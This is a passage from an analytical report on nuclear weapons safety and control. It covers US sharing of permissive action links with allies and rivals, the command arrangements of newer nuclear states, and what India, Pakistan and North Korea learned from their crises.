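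Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out the options in a memorandum of 29 May 1962, which accompanies Kennedy's order in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). He listed four possible purposes for a lock, from the easiest to the hardest:

1. Stop a single psychotic person from using a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
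3. Prevent unauthorized use by American or allied troops during a crisis or in combat.
4. Make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it.

Wiesner thought existing safeguards already partly served the first purpose. The new locks would protect against disturbed individuals and deter troops from acting on their own. They could not fully achieve the fourth purpose, which would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

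Most aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get a simple electromechanical lock that opened with a preset number. Some bombs would get an ordinary combination lock over the socket for an arming plug. Wiesner had no lock to offer for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon small enough for troops to use near the front line. On 6 June Kennedy chose the widest of five programmes, which covered American and allied weapons in Europe and on American carriers in European waters. It would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964. The US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on long-range missiles in the United States until a feasibility study was ready.

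Wiesner reassured people worried about readiness by pointing out that the American officer guarding a weapon could hold its code himself. The weapon would then be as ready as before, but the lock would no longer protect against that officer. The protection a PAL provides therefore depends on the rules about who knows the code.

Kennedy ordered PALs four months before the Cuban missile crisis, and Wiesner argued for them by pointing to things that might happen. Accidents had made officials uneasy about nuclear weapons in general. In January 1961 a bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and one of its two hydrogen bombs went through most of its arming steps. But a code lock mainly prevents unauthorized use, and it would not have prevented that crash. The PAL therefore fits poorly with the view that nuclear states improve only after a bad fright.

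### Britain and the Soviet Union

Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act in 1958 to let the United States share weapon information with an ally that had already made substantial progress on its own. In practice this meant Britain, and the two governments signed an agreement that July. They have routinely exchanged weapon designs ever since, according to an article by the political scientist Richard Ullman described in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France* (1989).

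Britain did not copy American methods of control. In a chapter of Narang and Sagan's book, Giles Arceneaux and Peter Feaver found that the Royal Air Force held complete weapons without electronic locks. The head of the air force could send the bombers to a holding area without civilian direction. British missile submarines still have no coded locks. Each prime minister writes a letter telling submarine commanders what to do if they lose contact with the government, and the crew keeps it in a safe on board.

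Britain knew about the American solution to the always/never dilemma and preferred a different one. Kennedy's programme included American weapons assigned to British forces, so some British crews probably worked with PALs on American bombs. British officers still resisted putting PALs on British weapons. They had a serious argument, since an enemy that destroyed London could also kill the only people able to send a code to a submarine.

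The Soviet case is less certain. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites American cooperation with Moscow on PALs as a precedent for improving one's own safety by making a rival safer. The clearest evidence is a December 1962 speech in which John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks publicly, where any Soviet official could read about them. Whether Americans also shared technical details in private, or whether Soviet designers used them, is much less clear. The United States seems to have chosen to make a good idea public rather than to transfer the technology.

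The United States had an interest in the Soviet Union keeping its nuclear weapons under control, because a Soviet officer who fired without orders could have killed millions of Americans. RAND warns that helping China with the technical side of AI safety may also improve China's capabilities, so it may be safer to discuss risk management and incident reporting. U.S. nuclear cooperation with France shows how hard it is to separate help with safety from help with capabilities.

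### Negative guidance for France

The Kennedy and Johnson administrations opposed an independent French nuclear force. A 1961 agreement let the United States share some secrets about training, planning and operating delivery systems, but it lapsed in 1966 when de Gaulle took France out of NATO's military command. Richard Nixon reversed the policy. In WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation*, the French analyst Bruno Tertrais dates the decision to 1970. Declassified papers summarized in History News Network's *Documents from Nixon and Ford Administrations Show U.S. Assistance* (2011) also put the start of U.S. assistance in 1970–71, earlier than the 1973 date in Ullman's article.

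American law still restricted what officials could reveal about warheads, so they used a method called negative guidance. French experts described what they were considering, and the Americans told them in general terms whether they were on the right track. History News Network's summary compares this to the game of twenty questions. The Americans could save the French months of work by ruling out bad ideas.

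Ullman thought the arrangement had almost certainly broken the law. The George H. W. Bush administration replied in 1989 that it had complied fully with the Atomic Energy Act. By then the two governments had given the exchange a firmer basis through a 1985 amendment covering the safety, security and reliability of nuclear activities.

Besides safety, the Americans advised France on ballistic missiles and on making warheads better able to survive their flight to the target. They wanted a stronger Western deterrent and a closer view of what France was building. Tertrais says that, as far as is publicly known, Washington never supplied a warhead design or anything else that France could not have developed itself. If he is right, the help mainly saved France time and money, and perhaps prevented some mistakes, though there is no way to know how many.

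The exchange had a drawback for France too, because its experts had to describe their designs to a foreign government, which only a fairly trusting ally would do.

The help did not lead France to adopt strict central control, and its military commanders kept a good deal of freedom. Arceneaux and Feaver report that the French president had a code to prove that a launch order was genuine, but that crews could apparently fire without waiting for it. A failed military coup in 1961 had directly affected the nuclear programme, but it hadn't led France to tighten control either.

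### Pakistan after 2001

Pakistan's army seized power in October 1999, a year and a half after the country's nuclear tests. The coup was bloodless, but the Carnegie Endowment warned that a future revolt could involve nuclear weapons. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States began a secret programme to help secure Pakistan's arsenal. Physics Today's *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007) relays the New York Times report that revealed the programme and put its cost at almost $100 million over six years.

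The arms control analyst Lewis (2010) reports in *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile* that the money bought Pakistan intrusion detectors, doorway monitors and equipment for tracking nuclear material. Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, trained about 200 Pakistanis, who then trained others at home. American advice also helped Pakistan set up a programme, similar to the American one, for screening people who work with nuclear weapons.

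Pakistan did not let the Americans visit its nuclear sites. The equipment went to the Strategic Plans Division, the military-led body that manages the arsenal, and the Americans did not know where it ended up. They therefore had no direct way to check whether their help was working.

The Bush administration also considered giving Pakistan PALs. According to the Times report, quoted at length in Lewis's *No PALs For Paks* (2007), many government nuclear experts favoured the idea, but State Department officials ruled that it would be illegal. The administration decided against it. The Columbia Journalism Review (2007) pointed to a conflicting MSNBC report that the United States had given Pakistan PAL technology and training in 2003. Lewis still maintained in 2010 that Pakistan had received no PALs. Both reports could be partly right if the training covered the general idea of coded control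 but not the American device. The programme is secret, so neither report can be confirmed.

Pakistan then built its own locks. General Khalid Kidwai, who ran the Strategic Plans Division, called them the "functional equivalent" of PALs. Lewis doubts this because he thinks a pilot or missile crew probably enters a code from outside the weapon, so an intruder could bypass the device more easily than an American PAL, which is built into the warhead. Still, Pakistan had adopted the idea, and even the name, without getting the hardware. In a statement quoted in Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007), its Foreign Office called the Times report distorted but acknowledged "efforts to learn from best practices of other countries". This is good evidence of vicarious learning, since officials named other countries as their source and Pakistan built locks as a result.

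Lewis also sees a danger in the help itself. In peacetime Pakistan stores its weapons in parts, which keeps them fairly safe from thieves. If its leaders believed that American advisers had learned where the parts were, they might assemble the weapons and move them out of their guarded bunkers early in a crisis, fearing that the United States would seize them or India would destroy them.

### Help came late

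| State | First test or weapon | When American help began | What the United States shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1949 | December 1962 at the latest | A public description of PALs; anything more is uncertain |
| Britain | 1952 | 1958 | Weapon designs and safety information |
| France | 1960 | 1970–72, after a narrower agreement in 1961 | Comments on French designs, missile technology and safety information |
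| Pakistan | Late 1980s | After September 2001 | Training and security equipment, but by most accounts no PALs |

Britain waited about six years for this help, France about ten and Pakistan more than ten. If the first years are the most dangerous, most of the help came after them. The delay was partly deliberate. The 1958 law required an ally to have made substantial progress before it could receive weapon information, so a beginner could not qualify. Washington also tried to stop the French and Pakistani programmes before it decided to make them safer, and it could not easily do both at once.

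### Why governments refuse or decline help

The main legal obstacle to sharing weapon safety and control technology is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not "to assist, encourage, or induce" any non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire nuclear weapons, or to gain control over them. The treaty counts a state as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1967. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea therefore count as non-nuclear-weapon states, even though they have nuclear weapons.

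It is debatable whether giving a state locks for its nuclear weapons counts as helping it make them. George Bunn, who helped draft the Non-Proliferation Treaty, thought the treaty was unclear on this kind of help, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. A device that only prevents use doesn't obviously assist manufacture. But fitting it inside a warhead could require the donor to discuss how the warhead works, and a state that trusted its locks might be more willing to deploy complete weapons.

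Lewis observes that determined administrations have found ways around the legal restrictions, and cites the help to France as an example. But France is an imperfect precedent for Pakistan. Although France had not signed the treaty in the 1970s, it met the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state because it had tested in 1960. Nixon therefore had to get around only American law, while a president who wanted to give Pakistan PALs would also have had to deal with Article I.

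Officials also worry that if a state builds nuclear weapons in defiance of the treaty and then receives American help to keep them safe and secure, other governments may conclude that the penalties will not last. Very few leaders would probably start a nuclear programme just to get that help. Recognition as a responsible nuclear power is more tempting, though, and safety help can look like a first step towards it.

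Another objection is that the recipient may learn too much. According to the Times report that Lewis quotes, some officials feared PALs would teach Pakistan about American weapons, and the Clinton administration had refused to share them with China in the early 1990s for the same reason. China was a recognized nuclear-weapon state, so Article I was a much smaller obstacle in China's case. Arceneaux and Feaver think China probably has locks now, either of its own design or obtained with Russian help.

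The United States refused to give China PALs but cooperated with it in other ways. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that China came late to civil nuclear safety and security and was "eager to learn". In 2016 the two countries opened a nuclear security training centre near Beijing. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear threats, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation, though Chinese and American experts met at the centre in July 2026.

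Recipients have their own reasons to refuse help. Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden "kill switch" that would let Washington disable their weapons. A government can't easily rule this out without taking the device apart, which the donor would not want. Lewis thinks the Pakistanis may also have had a more ordinary concern, since the French method would have required them to send weapon designers to talk to Americans and reveal how their warheads worked.

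Publishing the basic principles of PALs would avoid several of these problems, because published principles can't contain a hidden switch and the reader doesn't have to reveal anything in return. Lewis recalls that an American analyst proposed declassifying basic information about PALs after the 1999 coup. But publication would also offer less help, because the difficult part of a modern PAL is placing it so deep in a weapon that nobody can work around it, and governments want to keep that part secret.

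### Does learning explain who can fire?

Who holds the code to a weapon's lock matters more than the lock itself. *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* (Feaver, 1992) examines what would shape that decision in new nuclear states. Feaver had little reliable information, so he relied mainly on deduction. He considered whether these states might learn from the superpowers' experience, but Bell and Miller cite the article as arguing that learning does not appear to explain how command arrangements develop. Feaver gave more weight to civil-military relations and to how quickly a state believes it must be able to fire.

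Jordan Seng was more hopeful, arguing in his 1997 article "Less Is More" that a small arsenal is easier to control. A government with a dozen weapons needs few custodians and can choose them for their loyalty. It can also protect the weapons by hiding them, so it has less need to keep them ready to fire. Feaver objected that a government with a small, vulnerable arsenal has a strong reason to let local commanders use it in a crisis.

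South Africa fits Seng's argument well. It built six bombs and stored the two halves of each in separate vaults. Assembling one required the president to send orders through two ministers, who passed separate codes down parallel chains of command. Pakistan fits Feaver's objection better. It faces a stronger Indian army close to its main cities and plans to give commanders the ability to fire early in a crisis.

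Scholars paid little attention to command and control in later nuclear states after the 1990s. Arceneaux (2021), in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, noted that the frameworks Feaver and Sagan built just after the Cold War were still the most direct attempts to explain it. His 2022 chapter with Feaver examined every nuclear state except the two superpowers. Because every government must at some point give its forces the ability to use nuclear weapons, the chapter classified states by when they do so. Under delegative control, commanders have this ability in peacetime. Under conditional control they receive it early in a crisis, and under assertive control only late in one.

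| State | Type of control | Locks and storage |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Delegative | No coded locks on submarine missiles |
| France | Delegative in the Cold War; now disputed | Crews could apparently fire without the president's code |
| China | Assertive | Warheads stored apart from missiles; probably has locks |
| Israel | Assertive | Probably developed its own lock in the 1980s |
| South Africa | Assertive | Mechanical locks; bombs stored in halves |
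| India | Assertive | Probably has its own locks; now keeps some warheads on missiles |
| Pakistan | Conditional | Weapons stored in parts; technicians can probably bypass the locks |
| North Korea | Probably conditional | No evidence of locks |

The two states with the best access to American safety knowledge, Britain and France, gave their commanders the most freedom. South Africa and India kept much tighter control without comparable help. Evidence from eight secretive states can't establish a rule, but this pattern fits poorly with the idea that states control their weapons loosely because nobody has taught them how to control them better.

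Arceneaux and Feaver tested other explanations. The threat of a nuclear first strike predicted little, since China and India kept tight control even when their forces were vulnerable. A strong conventional enemy mattered more, as it did for Pakistan, North Korea and Cold War France. In several cases, states that planned to use nuclear weapons first or had politically powerful militaries also delegated control earlier. Habit was important too, since Britain and France kept their arrangements after the Soviet threat that had helped justify them disappeared.

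They concluded that each side in the old argument was partly right. The newer nuclear states had avoided accidental and unauthorized use, as optimists predicted, but several had put readiness ahead of safety, as pessimists predicted. Regional powers had taken some lessons from the superpowers but adapted them to their own purposes. This conclusion gives vicarious learning a larger role than Feaver's article did thirty years earlier, though still a secondary one.

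The optimists' predictions have held up so far, but this is less reassuring for Pakistan and North Korea than for the others. Both keep control centralized in peacetime but plan to loosen it in a crisis, so years of calm provide little evidence of how they would handle their weapons during one. An enemy that saw them moving warheads to their missiles could mistake a precaution for preparations to attack.

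### Pakistan and North Korea in recent years

Pakistan has recently strengthened the army's hold over its nuclear weapons. The prime minister chairs the National Command Authority, which formally decides on nuclear use, but Arceneaux and Feaver judge that the military has the real power. A constitutional amendment of November 2025 created a commander of the National Strategic Command, whom the prime minister appoints from the army on the army chief's recommendation. The change may clarify the chain of command, but it also reduces civilian influence over it.

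Kidwai once told a journalist that Pakistan's weapons would be "ready to go in no time", however far apart their parts were stored. Lewis sees this speed as the weak point. Once crews have assembled the weapons and driven them into the field, the vaults and guards that the United States helped to improve no longer protect them. Commanders might also receive the codes early in case communications failed, and then the locks would not protect the weapons either.

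In North Korea, Kim Jong Un alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, and a party committee keeps the warheads in peacetime. A law of September 2022 requires an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command system. This rule is meant to persuade an enemy that killing Kim would not prevent retaliation, and it is an extreme answer to the "always" half of the dilemma. The law doesn't specify how officers are to tell a real attack on the leadership from a broken communications link, and the weapons may have no coded locks to prevent a mistaken launch.

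## What India, Pakistan and North Korea learned, 1990 to 2026

India and Pakistan have had six militarized crises since they tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. These crises have not become steadily milder, as they should have if crises teach caution. Both governments have talked less about nuclear weapons over the years, but India has used more force. It took no military action in 2008, announced raids into Pakistani-held territory in 2016, bombed Pakistan in 2019 and fired missiles at Pakistani air bases in 2025.

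### Six crises and what each side concluded

Two accounts published in February 2026 cover this history from opposite sides. *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (Sood, 2026) is by a former Indian diplomat. *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* (Yusuf and Zeb, 2026) concentrates on Pakistan, where Moeed Yusuf served as national security adviser. The accounts differ on who was to blame but largely agree on the main events. The Line of Control in the table is the ceasefire line that divides Kashmir.

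| Crisis | How it began | What India did | What Pakistan did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999, Kargil | Pakistani troops secretly occupied heights on India's side of the Line of Control | Fought to retake the heights without crossing the line | Withdrew under American pressure |
| 2001–02 | Gunmen attacked India's parliament and, five months later, an army camp at Kaluchak | Mobilized about 800,000 troops but did not attack | Mobilized faster than India, tested missiles and arrested militants |
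| 2008, Mumbai | Ten gunmen from Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group based in Pakistan, began attacks in which 174 people died | Took no military action | Put its forces on alert and began a crackdown on the group |
| 2016, Uri | Militants killed 19 soldiers at an Indian army camp | Announced raids across the Line of Control | Denied that the raids had happened |
| 2019, Pulwama | A suicide bomber killed at least 40 Indian paramilitary police | Bombed a site at Balakot, beyond Kashmir | Aimed near Indian military targets, shot down a jet and freed its pilot |
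| 2025, Pahalgam | Gunmen killed 26 people at a tourist spot in Kashmir | Fired missiles and drones deep into Pakistan | Shot down several Indian jets and struck targets in India |

India drew two different lessons from Kargil. Sood says that India's restraint helped it politically, since even China advised a return to the old positions. But Bell and Miller report that Indian officials also concluded they could fight and win a limited war against a nuclear-armed enemy, and began to develop a doctrine for one. Pakistan lost the heights but still believed that its nuclear weapons protected it from a larger Indian attack. It publicized its new command arrangements and lowered its threshold for using the weapons.

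In 2001–02, India's reserve formations took more than a month to reach the border, and by then Pakistan was ready for them. According to Sood, the mobilization cost about $1.5 billion and led to 798 casualties, although the two countries never went to war. Indian strategists then discussed a plan known as Cold Start, in which brigades would quickly make shallow attacks meant to be too limited to provoke nuclear retaliation. Indian officials said they had not adopted the plan, but Pakistan cited the discussion of it to justify the Nasr, a short-range, nuclear-capable missile that can reach 70 kilometres.

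During that crisis General Kidwai, who ran Pakistan's nuclear forces, told visiting physicists that Pakistan might use the weapons in response to the loss of much of its territory or armed forces, economic strangulation, or internal upheaval caused by India. Bell and Miller read the list as a sign that Pakistan wanted nuclear weapons to deter much more than an invasion. Yusuf and Zeb think Pakistan described extreme situations to reassure foreign governments that it would not use the weapons early in a war. The term "economic strangulation" is vague enough to support either reading.

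Fear of nuclear escalation helped hold India back after the Mumbai attack. Pakistan's leaders became more confident in their deterrent, but according to Yusuf and Zeb they also worried that nuclear threats would turn other governments against Pakistan, which was already blamed for terrorism. Indian officials wanted an option that Pakistan could not block. Some became interested in counterforce. They reasoned that if India could credibly threaten to destroy Pakistan's long-range nuclear weapons, it could punish Pakistan with conventional weapons.

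Pakistan's denial in 2016 meant that its government did not have to retaliate, but it may also have encouraged India to go further the next time. In 2019 India bombed undisputed Pakistani territory for the first time since 1971, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi later boasted that the air force had called Pakistan's nuclear bluff. Pakistan's leaders decided they had to answer such strikes or India would treat them as normal. Yusuf and Zeb add that Pakistan may have become more confident in its ability to control escalation and less trusting of Washington, because American officials had at first pressed it not to retaliate.

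India and Pakistan have come to rely on the United States to end their crises, and much of what they say publicly during a crisis is meant for Washington. This has worked so far, but in May 2025 Vice President JD Vance called the fighting "fundamentally none of our business" days before American officials helped to stop it. Relying on a mediator also gives the two governments little practice in ending a crisis themselves.

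### Did fear make Musharraf moderate?

Cohen sees Pakistan as another case in which fear of nuclear war made a reckless leader cautious, as he thinks it did with Khrushchev and Mao. He dates Pakistan's nuclear weapons to about 1990. By his figures, the Kashmir conflict killed 30 people in 1988 and almost 2,000 in 1992. The yearly toll had passed 4,500 by 2001, but by 2012 it was nearly back to where it had been before 1990. (His article also calls 2012 "almost as dangerous as 1999", which contradicts these figures and is probably a slip.)

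Cohen places the turning point in late May 2002. After the attack at Kaluchak, India threatened to invade, and Pakistan tested missiles and threatened a nuclear response. General Pervez Musharraf, who had led the army during the Kargil war, now ruled Pakistan. Cohen, who interviewed him in 2010, writes that he "hardly slept" and feared that nuclear war was imminent. On 1 June Musharraf warned both sides against miscalculation. A year later he said he was "two hundred percent" sure there would be no war, because the leaders understood its hazards. He and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, later authorized secret talks that may have come close to settling the Kashmir dispute.

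Some of the evidence for Musharraf's fear is indirect. Cohen finds that Pakistani newspapers gave the crisis about eight times as much coverage in the last week of May as they had after the attack on India's parliament. That shows public alarm but is little evidence of how Musharraf himself felt. An interview he gave eight years later is also weak evidence, since by then he had reason to present himself as having learned the value of peace.

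His statements soon after the scare suggest a different lesson. On 17 June 2002 he said that Pakistan had been "compelled to show that we do not bluff". In December he said that if Indian troops took one step across the border or the Line of Control, "it would not be a conventional war", and he credited Pakistan's warning with making India pull back. Yusuf and Zeb, who quote the December remark, regard it as grandstanding for a domestic audience after the danger had passed. Even so, he publicly credited a nuclear threat with success, so it is not clear that he had learned such threats are too dangerous to make.

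Pressure from the United States could also explain the change. Cohen admits that this pressure coincided with the fear, but argues that Pakistan gave Washington only lip service, handing no militants over to India and later releasing many of those it had arrested. Sood describes a larger concession. In early June, Musharraf promised the American deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, that he would do his utmost to end infiltration into Indian Kashmir permanently. By the end of the month, infiltration and firing across the line had fallen by 90 percent. Because the drop came soon after both the scare and the American demand, the timing doesn't establish which mattered more. A ceasefire in 2003 and a new Indian fence along much of the line probably helped keep deaths low afterwards.

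Cohen wrote in 2015 that relations between India and Pakistan had "slowly but steadily improved". In September 2026, Nirupama Rao, a former head of India's foreign service, wrote in The Straits Times' *India-Pakistan ties* that the relationship was "perhaps colder than at almost any point since 1947".

Part of his forecast has held up. Pakistan has not sent its own troops to seize Indian-held territory again, as it did at Kargil. Deaths in Kashmir rose again to several hundred a year in the late 2010s but stayed far below the 2001 level. This is roughly what one would expect if fear makes leaders avoid land grabs.

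The forecast of a wider calm failed. The Mumbai attack came six years after the 2002 scare, when Pakistan's army chief was Ashfaq Kayani, who had been director general of military operations during that crisis. Sood cites intercepted calls and a captured gunman as credible evidence that Pakistan's military intelligence agency was involved, which Pakistan denies. If Sood is right, living through the scare did not restrain Musharraf's successors as Cohen expected. Cohen's theory also barely addresses a defender that grows bolder, and since 2016 India has been the first to use military force across the line after each major attack.

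### Why states may learn little, or learn the wrong things

To explain India's growing boldness, Bell and Miller argue that states learn poorly, that the lessons they do learn need not be stabilizing, and that a restrained state may change course if its rival exploits its restraint.

Waltz thought the danger of being conquered forces states to learn. Bell and Miller reply that conquest has become rare since 1945, and that nuclear weapons protect their owners from it even more. The safer a state's arsenal makes it, the more mistakes it can survive. This helps explain why governments keep wasteful or provocative forces for decades. The argument is less convincing about nuclear war itself, which few governments could expect to survive.

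The military's preference for offensive plans and the secrecy around nuclear weapons also hinder learning. After Kargil, Pakistan's army wanted to keep up the story that insurgents had started the fighting. The civilian government did not hold even a semi-official inquiry, largely because it feared the military would oppose one. Naeem Salik, a retired officer of the division that manages Pakistan's arsenal, writes that secrecy had discouraged discussion of nuclear strategy even inside the armed forces. Pakistan could read a large literature on American and NATO doctrine, yet its own doctrine lagged far behind its weapons, so access to other countries' experience was not enough for it to learn from them.

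India did hold an inquiry into Kargil and published a report in 2000, but it still became more willing to fight limited wars. Openness may help a government learn more from a crisis without making it more cautious.

Bell and Miller expect people to fit the evidence from a crisis to what they already believe, because it is seldom clear what nuclear weapons achieved in it. Neither India nor Pakistan had to change its mind after 2019. Modi could say that India had shown Pakistan's threats to be empty, while Pakistanis could say that the same threats had stopped India from carrying out the missile strikes it had prepared.

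A government may also learn that threats work, as Bell and Miller think Pakistan did. They add that the United States could reasonably conclude from the Cold War that an intense arms race helps defeat a rival. Even when leaders learn a stabilizing lesson, hardliners or a new government can reverse it.

One argument about nuclear learning concerns a state that learns restraint while its rival does not. At first, India largely behaved as optimists expect new nuclear states to behave. It had a small arsenal under civilian control, stored its weapons in separate parts and planned to use them only in retaliation. In February 1999, while Pakistan's army was already preparing the Kargil operation, Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee went to Pakistan and signed the Lahore Declaration, which committed both countries to measures against nuclear accidents and miscalculation.

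India kept its promise not to use nuclear weapons first, but in 2003 it made its doctrine more threatening in several ways:

- It promised "massive" retaliation, where it had earlier promised "punitive" retaliation.
- It reserved the right to answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons.
- It threatened nuclear retaliation for a nuclear attack on its forces anywhere, which would include Indian troops who had invaded Pakistan.

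India later kept some of its weapons fully assembled, made its missiles more accurate and invested in missile defence. Each step gave Pakistan more reason to fear losing its weapons in a first strike.

Bell and Miller trace India's 2003 changes partly to Pakistan's behaviour and partly to the example of established nuclear powers such as the United States, which also reserved the option of answering chemical and biological attacks with nuclear weapons. India learned vicariously from these powers, but their policies were less restrained than its own.

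The argument puts too much of the blame on Pakistan in places. Sood points out that India's arsenal also has to deter China, so rivalry with Pakistan can't fully explain its growth. Bell and Miller put India's arsenal at 25 to 40 warheads in 2000 and Pakistan's at 15 to 20. Akhtar's *Stability under Pressure* (2026) gives January 2026 estimates of 190 for India and 170 for Pakistan. The estimate for Pakistan was also 170 in 2024. If India took Pakistan's silence in 2016 as permission to strike harder, India has exploited restraint too.

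Bell and Miller expect learning to be even harder for newer nuclear states than it was for the United States and the Soviet Union. Many of these states lie close to their enemies, face more than one nuclear rival and have unstable politics. Better sensors and more accurate weapons make small arsenals easier to destroy. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also does not recognize newcomers as nuclear-weapon states, which gives them another reason for secrecy.

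### Signs of restraint and better procedures

Neither India nor Pakistan seems to have come close to ordering a nuclear strike in recent years. Yusuf and Zeb examined the five crises from 2001–02 to 2025 and found no public evidence that Pakistan had begun preparing nuclear weapons for use. Pakistan does not keep its weapons ready to fire, so it would have to take several steps before it could credibly threaten to use them. Yusuf and Zeb regard most of Pakistan's missile tests and warnings as noise, meant to get the attention of India and the United States.

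Their finding leaves out Kargil, where the evidence is more troubling. Bruce Riedel, who worked on the crisis in the Clinton White House, later wrote that American intelligence had detected signs of Pakistani nuclear preparations. Sood notes that Musharraf and India both denied moving nuclear weapons. Unconfirmed reports also described unusual activity at Pakistani nuclear sites in 2002, and Bell and Miller say that India put its nuclear forces on alert in 2019. Governments hide such preparations when they can, so the lack of public evidence is encouraging but not conclusive.

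India and Pakistan have also built up some useful routines. They exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities as usual on 1 January 2002, while their armies were mobilizing. They gave each other notice of missile tests during that crisis, and in 2005 they formally agreed to do so. They made another agreement, on nuclear accidents, in 2007.

India and Pakistan have done less well at talking during a crisis, the problem that Washington and Moscow tried to solve with their hotline. They did not use the line between their military operations chiefs during the 2001–02 crisis. In November 2008 a prisoner posing as India's foreign minister telephoned Pakistan's president and threatened an imminent attack. Pakistan's military began extra preparations, and hours passed before the American secretary of state confirmed that the call was a hoax. In the 2019 crisis, India turned down a request from Pakistan's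 prime minister, Imran Khan, to speak to his Indian counterpart, Narendra Modi.

Salik's book *Learning to Live with the Bomb* gives the most detailed argument that Pakistan's nuclear institutions have learned. According to Michael Krepon's review on Arms Control Wonk, Salik finds important progress since 1998 in screening staff, guarding the weapons and controlling them in peacetime. Pakistan also tightened its export controls. Officers in the division that manages the arsenal stay for long periods, which preserves their knowledge but, Salik concedes, can lead to groupthink.

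Salik calls this learning simple rather than complex, because Pakistan improved how it looks after its weapons without reconsidering whether its growing nuclear requirements served its security. The hardest practical problem he identifies is how to command nuclear and conventional forces fighting in the same area. His account is compatible with much of Bell and Miller's, since Pakistan could have become better at preventing theft and accidents in peacetime while its plans for a crisis became more dangerous.

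### The lessons of May 2025

After the fighting of May 2025, Pakistan created an Army Rocket Force Command to handle only conventional missiles. Akhtar, a Pakistani scholar, says a separate command makes it easier to tell conventional forces from nuclear ones. The separation addresses part of the problem Salik described. The new command also gives Pakistan more ways to strike India without using nuclear weapons.

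Elizabeth Threlkeld, an American specialist on South Asia, thinks the second purpose is typical of what both countries learned. In *Why the Next India-Pakistan War Will Escalate* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), she writes that military planners in both countries spent the following year "drawing lessons about how to inflict greater damage" on each other. They concluded that the next major clash would depend on striking faster, farther and in greater volume, and both countries have bought weapons and reorganized their forces accordingly. The planners also seem increasingly sure that heavier conventional fighting would not lead to nuclear war.

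Political promises also add to the pressure on India to retaliate. Two days after the ceasefire, Modi said that India would answer terrorist attacks on its own terms, would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail" and would treat governments that support terrorists like the terrorists themselves. Yusuf and Zeb call such promises a commitment trap because an Indian government that has made them will find it hard to do nothing after the next attack.

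Pakistani analysts disagree about how well their country's nuclear weapons worked. Akhtar argues that they worked because they prevented a full-scale war. Tasleem (2026), in *How the bomb failed to deliver security in Pakistan*, replies that the country's leaders had promised far more. Under their policy of full-spectrum deterrence, nuclear weapons were supposed to prevent aggression at every level, yet India struck deep inside Pakistan.

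Tasleem sees a change of thinking in how Pakistan marked two anniversaries in May 2026. The government celebrated the previous year's fighting with posters and public events but left nuclear missiles out of the displays. The anniversary of the 1998 nuclear tests passed quietly. She also gives a political reason, which makes the evidence less clear. The army can take credit for success in battle more easily than for a bomb that scientists built and a civilian government decided to test.

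Pakistan's new weapons are better evidence of the shift. According to War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, Pakistan can use its Fatah-II rockets and Fatah-IV cruise missiles, with a range of up to 700 kilometres, for conventional strikes on Indian air bases and ammunition depots.

This is close to the lesson that optimists wanted new nuclear states to learn, which is that nuclear weapons are good for deterring a major attack and little else. But both countries also believe there is plenty of room to fight below the nuclear level. The stability-instability paradox predicts this outcome. A government can lose faith in nuclear threats and become more willing to use its other weapons.

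The main danger then is that one side mistakes a conventional attack for the start of a nuclear war. In May 2025 India hit Nur Khan air base, which is next to the headquarters of the agency that oversees Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistani officials could have seen the strike as an attempt to disable those weapons. Tasleem describes the reverse risk, that India might mistake a conventional Pakistani missile for a nuclear one. Threlkeld, quoted in Dawn's *Next India-Pakistan conflict may be ‘more dangerous’, analysts warn*, expects future fighting to involve "deeper strikes, shorter timelines, and new domains", which would leave officials less time to correct such a mistake.

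Even the events of 2025 are open to different readings. Akhtar says Pakistan showed restraint by not convening its National Command Authority, the body that decides on nuclear use. Yusuf and Zeb say the prime minister called a meeting, then cancelled it as American diplomacy peaked. Both accounts can be true, but in Akhtar's the government kept nuclear weapons in the background, while in Yusuf and Zeb's it briefly drew attention to them.

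The Caravan's *Foggy Slope to Armageddon* compares the two countries to people walking on a slope in thick fog, who can find out how steep it is only by taking another step. Experience can make them overconfident, because planners may treat a crisis that ended safely as evidence that the next step will be safe, when it shows only that the earlier steps were survivable.

### North Korea

North Korea's confrontation with the United States in 2017 came eleven years after its first nuclear test. During the confrontation, it carried out its sixth and most powerful test, launched its first intercontinental missiles, fired other missiles over Japan and threatened to fire more into the sea near Guam, an American territory. President Donald Trump threatened it with "fire and fury". Kim Jong Un then turned to diplomacy and met Trump three times in 2018 and 2019, but they did not agree on disarmament.

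North Korea's conduct towards Washington was much calmer in 2025. It had gone eight years without a nuclear test, and it launched no intercontinental missiles that year. In September Kim said he was open to talks if the United States stopped demanding that he give up his weapons. On the surface this fits the nuclear learning hypothesis, because more careful behaviour followed a dangerous confrontation.

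Other parts of the record fit Cohen's theory poorly. Kim had declared his nuclear force complete in November 2017, so he had less need to keep testing. In 2022 he resumed intercontinental missile tests and adopted the law that threatens automatic nuclear retaliation. He also sent thousands of troops to fight for Russia against Ukraine in 2024 and 2025, a bold step for a leader who had supposedly become cautious. Outsiders know too little to say whether Kim feared imminent nuclear war in 2017, as the theory would require.

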